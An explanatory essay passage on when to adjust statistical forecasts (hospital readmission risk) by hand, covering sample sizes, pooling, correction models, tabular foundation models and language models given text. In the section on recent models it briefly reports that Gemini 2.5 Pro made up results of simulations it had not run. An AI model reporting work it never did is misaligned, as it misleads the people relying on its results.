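Suppose three past patients went home to houses without heating and one of them returned. This is almost no evidence about the true rate of return. If the true rate were 0.8%, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one return among three patients. If it were 90.6%, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing one or none. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 1% to 91%, which is consistent with adjusting the prediction far upward, far downward or not at all.

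To tell two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 40% and 20%, the formula gives $7.84\times0.40/0.04$, or about 80 patients per group. Telling 40% from 30% takes about 350 per group. The Swiss patients' risk was about 3.7% if they lived alone and 3.4% otherwise. Detecting that difference would take about 60,000 patients per group, so it isn't surprising that a study of 62,109 patients couldn't distinguish it from chance.

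Even with an unlimited number of other patients for comparison, the hospital would still need about 47 patients with the fact to tell 40% from 20%. If the fact applies to one patient in 1,000, the hospital would have to wait for about 47,000 patients. Confirming that a feature improves the forecasts also takes a large test set. For equal numbers of patients like A and B, knowing their living arrangements lowers the Brier score by 0.0036, and detecting that improvement by the same standard would take about 1,800 unseen patients.

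### Borrowing from similar facts

A hospital can use a fact before it has that many cases, provided it doesn't rely on them alone. Meehl's sociologist could predict the effect of a broken leg because it belonged to a wider class of injuries, and a statistician can do the same with numbers. Suppose the hospital has seen several hundred patients with various housing problems, such as no hot water or a broken lift, and 40% of them returned. It can treat that rate as if it came from 20 earlier patients without heating, and then add the three real ones:

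$$\frac{0.4\times20+1}{20+3}=39\%.$$

If all three had returned, the estimate would be 48% instead of 100%. A weight of 20 cases is about right if the true rates for different housing problems typically differ by 11 percentage points. If the rates are closer together, the wider class should get more weight. Pooling the differences between outcomes and forecasts is also better than pooling the raw rates, because people with housing problems may also be sicker, and the forecasts already reflect that.

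Pooling data has worked well in retail. *SKU demand forecasting in the presence of promotions* (2009), a study of grocery sales, found that pooling almost always improved forecasts. (An SKU is a single product line.) Simple methods did very well in weeks without promotions, but in promotion weeks a method with explicit features was substantially more accurate. In *On the identification of sales forecasting models in the presence of promotions*, Trapero, Kourentzes and Fildes pooled information from established products to forecast promotions for items with little history, and their model did substantially better than experts.

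A published estimate can also serve as a starting point if the study controlled for features similar to those in the model. For example, a hospital whose model already includes diagnoses and length of stay should start from the Swiss study's fully adjusted estimate of 8% higher odds for patients who live alone. Starting from the 23% that the study found before adjusting for illness would count some of the effect of illness twice.

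### When nobody can refit the model

Many offices can't retrain the model they use. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that some jurisdictions lack the data or staff to train their own and have to buy one or use a publicly available one. If an input is wrong, as in Allegheny County, these offices can still correct it and run the model again. If the model lacks a relevant fact, they can fit a small second model to the original model's errors.

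The second model needs more than the new fact. Take equal numbers of patients like A and B, and define the error as the outcome minus the forecast. Among patients who live alone, the average error is only 3.6 points, because most of them are like B and already had forecasts that were nearly right. Adding 3.6 points for everyone who lives alone would give A 25.6% and B 41.6%, when both should be at 40%. But if the second model also receives the first model's forecast $f$, it can learn the rule

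$$\text{correction}=20+20Z-f,$$

where everything is in percentage points and $Z$ is 1 for someone who lives alone. This adds 18 points for A and 2 for B, and lowers both forecasts to 20% if they live with others.

The rule works so well because the forecast happens to contain all the information in the features about living arrangements. When a forecast doesn't, the second model also needs the features that best predict the new fact. It should learn from cases that the first model wasn't trained on, since the first model's errors on its own training cases are misleadingly small. This method estimates only a few numbers, so it can work with much less data than full retraining. The cruder of the two prostate-cancer calculators that Nieboer and colleagues tested had the same advantage.

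Some knowledge, such as a doctor's impression that a patient looks unwell, is too hard to define as a feature, but the hospital can use the expert's judgement as an input instead. The group test of Alur and colleagues can do this, since its regression gives no weight to an expert's answer that adds nothing. They also extend their guarantee to free text. A second model turns a doctor's notes into a forecast that a simple linear correction can't improve much, and that forecast replaces the doctor's yes or no. In either case the doctor should comment on every patient, because a blank would be ambiguous. If she gives a number, *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* suggests asking for an adjustment based on her private information rather than a full forecast.

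Another option is *learning to defer*, or training a program to decide which cases to hand to a person. It needs past cases with the model's forecast, the person's own prediction and the outcome, and it learns to use a case's features to identify where the person tends to do better. The first nurse in the section on testing experts ignored the records and asked only about help at home. She was right for 84 of the 100 patients with a 20% forecast but only 40 of the 100 with an 80% forecast, while the model was right for 80 in each group. A program that sent her the first group and left the second to the model would be right for 164 of the 200 patients, four more than the model alone.

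However, the program chooses whether to defer a case before anyone has discovered the hidden fact. It can learn that nurses often know something useful about a certain kind of patient, but not that this patient broke a leg this morning. Deferring a case also wastes the model's forecast if the nurse ignores it. Deferral is a good way to direct scarce attention, but staff still need a way to object to the program's decisions in the cases it keeps.

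### Adding a column without retraining

Some newer models make it much quicker to add a feature. A *tabular foundation model* is a neural network trained in advance on many tables so that it can make predictions from a new table without further training. The best known is TabPFN, which learned from artificial tables. As *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) explains, the user supplies past cases with their outcomes alongside the new cases, and the network makes its predictions in a single pass. A hospital that has recorded living arrangements can add the column and run the model again.

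These models are now among the most accurate for tables of ordinary size. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developer's report on its latest version, describes a model that accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 features and ranks first on seven benchmarks. On the benchmark with the most varied data, carefully tuned neural networks did better on very large tables, on cases from after the training period, and on new groups such as patients from another hospital. But for tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN matched the best alternatives on later cases and new groups.

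But the hospital still has to collect the data. *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) notes that the performance of tabular foundation models depends heavily on the number of examples they receive. Three patients without heating would give such a model very few examples. A table of past cases also can't show the effect of something that has never happened before.

### Telling a model in words

A language model can take in a fact about a single case without a new column or any past examples. In *Context is Key*, Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024) tested this on 71 forecasting tasks in which the numbers alone weren't enough. In one, the text explains that a cash machine will be out of service, so withdrawals should fall to zero. In another, it identifies the numbers as the output of solar panels, which produce nothing at night. The most accurate method on average was to ask Llama 3.1 405B directly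 for a forecast, and including the text improved its score by 67.1%. Some small models did worse with the text than without it. GPT-4o did well on most tasks but sometimes missed by more than five times the range of the true values.

The models in that test are now old, so their mistakes are a poor guide to how current models fail. The task design is a more lasting limitation. Williams and colleagues chose relevant text and sometimes changed the numbers to match it, so the models rarely had to judge whether the earlier numbers already reflected the news. *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (2026) cites research from 2025 which found that text helps most when it contains something that can't be inferred from the series, such as a future event. A hidden fact should change a forecast only if it meets the same condition.

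Language models are also less reliable with numbers than specialised forecasting models. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) therefore has a numerical model generate several possible futures and a language model pick the ones that best fit the text. This should prevent wild forecasts, but it could limit how much a decisive fact can change the forecast. If none of the generated futures has withdrawals falling to zero, the language model can't pick that outcome for the broken cash machine.

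### Whether language models move far enough

Reading a fact correctly is easier than knowing how much it should change a forecast. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compared how small open models and a crowd of human forecasters changed their forecasts after news, using 1,613 pairs of a forecasting question and a related news item. The models changed their forecasts too little, and giving them more news didn't help. They agreed with the crowd on whether the forecast should rise, fall or stay put at most 35% of the time, or 49% when asked only for the direction. The scale could explain some of this, since the models gave their forecasts as whole numbers from 1 to 10 and couldn't report a shift of two or three percentage points.

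More recent models can do the arithmetic if they have all the numbers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify fictional proteins from experimental results, and told them how likely each protein was beforehand and how to work out the chance of every result. The models strayed far from Bayes' rule without step-by-step reasoning, but the best were nearly exact when they used it. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the results of simulations it hadn't run. Once it could run code, it ran the simulations and came close to the right answer. But a nurse can rarely tell a model how likely each piece of evidence would be, and finding that out is usually the hard part.

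Double counting is a problem for these models too. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), models received six reports about a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources, and each report was right 65% of the time. Starting from even odds, three matching reports from one source raise the probability to 86% if their errors are independent, but only to 65% if they are copies of each other. The models received information on how closely the reports were related, and sometimes also an instruction to count each source only once.

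When the errors were independent, that instruction made Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol discard good evidence. Their average squared distance from the right probability rose by 0.044, which is almost the error of the rule itself, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly perfect. The instruction hurt the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 when the errors were independent but helped it when the reports were copies. A general warning against double counting is therefore a poor substitute for telling the model how much the evidence overlaps.

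Other tests found mistakes in different directions. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that models overreacted to new data when searching for better molecules and reactions. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models roughly followed Bayes' rule in imaginary trials, but that the order of the evidence affected them when it shouldn't have. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that explicitly updates the odds after each piece of evidence, and warns that simply multiplying the likelihood ratios overcounts related evidence.

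These results come from different models and tasks, so they don't support a general correction such as doubling or halving a language model's suggested shift. An office can instead test the language model on the office's own past cases by supplying the original forecast and the new fact, hiding the outcome, and comparing the Brier scores before and after the adjustment. It also helps to give the language model the features the forecast used and how common the fact is among similar cases, because without those details it is no more able than the nurse to tell A from B.

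### How overrides can spoil the next model

Retraining uses past outcomes to predict what will happen in similar cases, but overrides can change those outcomes. Suppose nurses arrange a home visit for every patient they find living alone, and the visits cut these patients' risk of readmission from 40% to 20%, the same as for everyone else. When the hospital retrains the model with living arrangements as a feature, the new model forecasts 20% for everyone, because patients living alone were readmitted no more often than others. If the hospital then cancels the visits because the forecasts are below its 30% threshold, the risk for patients living alone returns to 40%.

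The nurses were right about the risk, but because their visits worked, the data no longer show it. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) uses simulations to show how a model can get worse over successive updates when its makers ignore the effect of interventions. Recording the visits as well as the living arrangements helps if some patients living alone weren't visited. If all of them were, the hospital needs data from before the visits began or a trial that assigns visits at random. Such a trial may be hard to justify for patients the hospital believes are at high risk.

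Nurses also need to record why they override a forecast, because a log that shows only a change from 22% to 40% gives the analyst nothing to turn into a feature. If they record living arrangements only when they override, the new feature will identify only patients who live alone and also worried a nurse, whose risk differs from that of other patients who live alone. Nurses therefore need to record living arrangements even when they don't change the forecast. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) has a language model revise sales forecasts through a restricted set of actions and attach evidence to each one, partly because manual adjustments can be biased or undocumented. People could document their own adjustments on a simple form with fields for the fact, its source, when they learned it and the size of the adjustment.

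### When to override anyway

How often a fact occurs gives a rough idea of whether to wait for data. If the hospital sees ten patients a week who have no heating, it will have 47 in about five weeks, and retraining is clearly worthwhile. If it sees one a month, reaching 47 will take almost four years, and the effect may have changed by then. In the meantime, a modest adjustment based on similar housing problems is more sensible than ignoring the fact or relying on the last case anyone remembers.

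Even a five-week wait is too long for some facts. After a distribution shift such as the closure of the home-visiting service, a manager should immediately adjust all the affected forecasts, then replace the adjustment when enough new outcomes arrive.

A one-off override is still the better choice when a fact is too rare to collect, its effect is clear from other experience, and the decision is due before anyone could refit the model. For example, a forecaster who learns that a professor has broken his leg should lower the forecast that he will go to the cinema, without first collecting data on other professors with broken legs. An override is also better when a client reveals a fact in confidence, which a case worker may be allowed to consider but not to store in a database. She can usually still record the original and revised forecasts, so that someone can later check whether her overrides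 improve them.
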